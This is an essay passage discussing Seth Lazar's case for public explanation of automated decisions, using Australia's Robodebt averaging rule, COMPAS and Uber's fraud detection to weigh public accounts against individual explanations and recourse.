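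Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of his examples, shows what this would catch. The government's software sent thousands of demands to repay benefits, using a rule that averaged people's income. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so it looks as though she was earning while she claimed. A letter about her alleged debt might leave her searching for a mistake in her records. An explanation of the scheme would show that the rule was wrong for everyone with uneven earnings. A class action eventually exposed the rule, after people had received the demands.

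Lazar accepts that in much of medicine it is enough to test the results, as clinical trials do for a drug that nobody fully understands, because researchers can measure whether a treatment works and doctors generally want what their patients want. He doubts that this is enough for most uses of computers to exercise power, where the outcome may be hard to measure and the institution's interests may differ from those of the people affected. He also argues that an institution must do more than justify its decisions, because the public needs to know how it reached them, even and perhaps especially when they were wrong.

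A company might object that people will cheat if they know how its system works. Lazar answers that the company can explain the system in private to the public's representatives. This would suit a fraud detector, but most citizens would have to trust the representatives' word. The representatives would also need the program itself as well as its results, because the outsiders who studied COMPAS without its formula are still arguing about what they found.

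The argument is also stronger for governments than for companies. A benefits agency acts in the public's name. Lazar thinks an ordinary company only has the public's permission to operate, so it must show that it has that permission but may not have to meet every standard of fair procedure. Platforms that enforce the law on the state's behalf fall between the two. His case for public explanation therefore applies clearly to a sentencing score or a housing rule, and less clearly to a credit bureau or Uber.

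### What a driver would lose

If Uber published its rules for detecting fraud, along with tests showing that 98% of the detours it flagged were dishonest, the public could judge whether the system was acceptable overall, but not whether a particular decision was right. The driver who met the closed road is among the other 2%, and he couldn't learn from the report which trip had counted against him or when it took place. He therefore wouldn't know that he needed to produce the notice about the roadworks.

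Relying only on a public account of the rules would also deprive people of recourse. A person refused housing needs to know how the rules applied to her own assets and home, but a public account would leave her to work out which rule she had failed. People who could afford advice would manage this better than people who couldn't.

Lazar doesn't propose such an exchange. He thinks fair procedure includes letting a person who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and defend herself, and he calls the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument for an individual right to explanation complementary to his own. But an institution trying to save money could easily adopt only half of his view, publishing an annual report but no longer writing proper letters.

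The public would lose too, because inspectors often learn what to investigate from the people a system has harmed. Reuters reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the French drivers seek data about the automated decisions that affected their work, and that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation.
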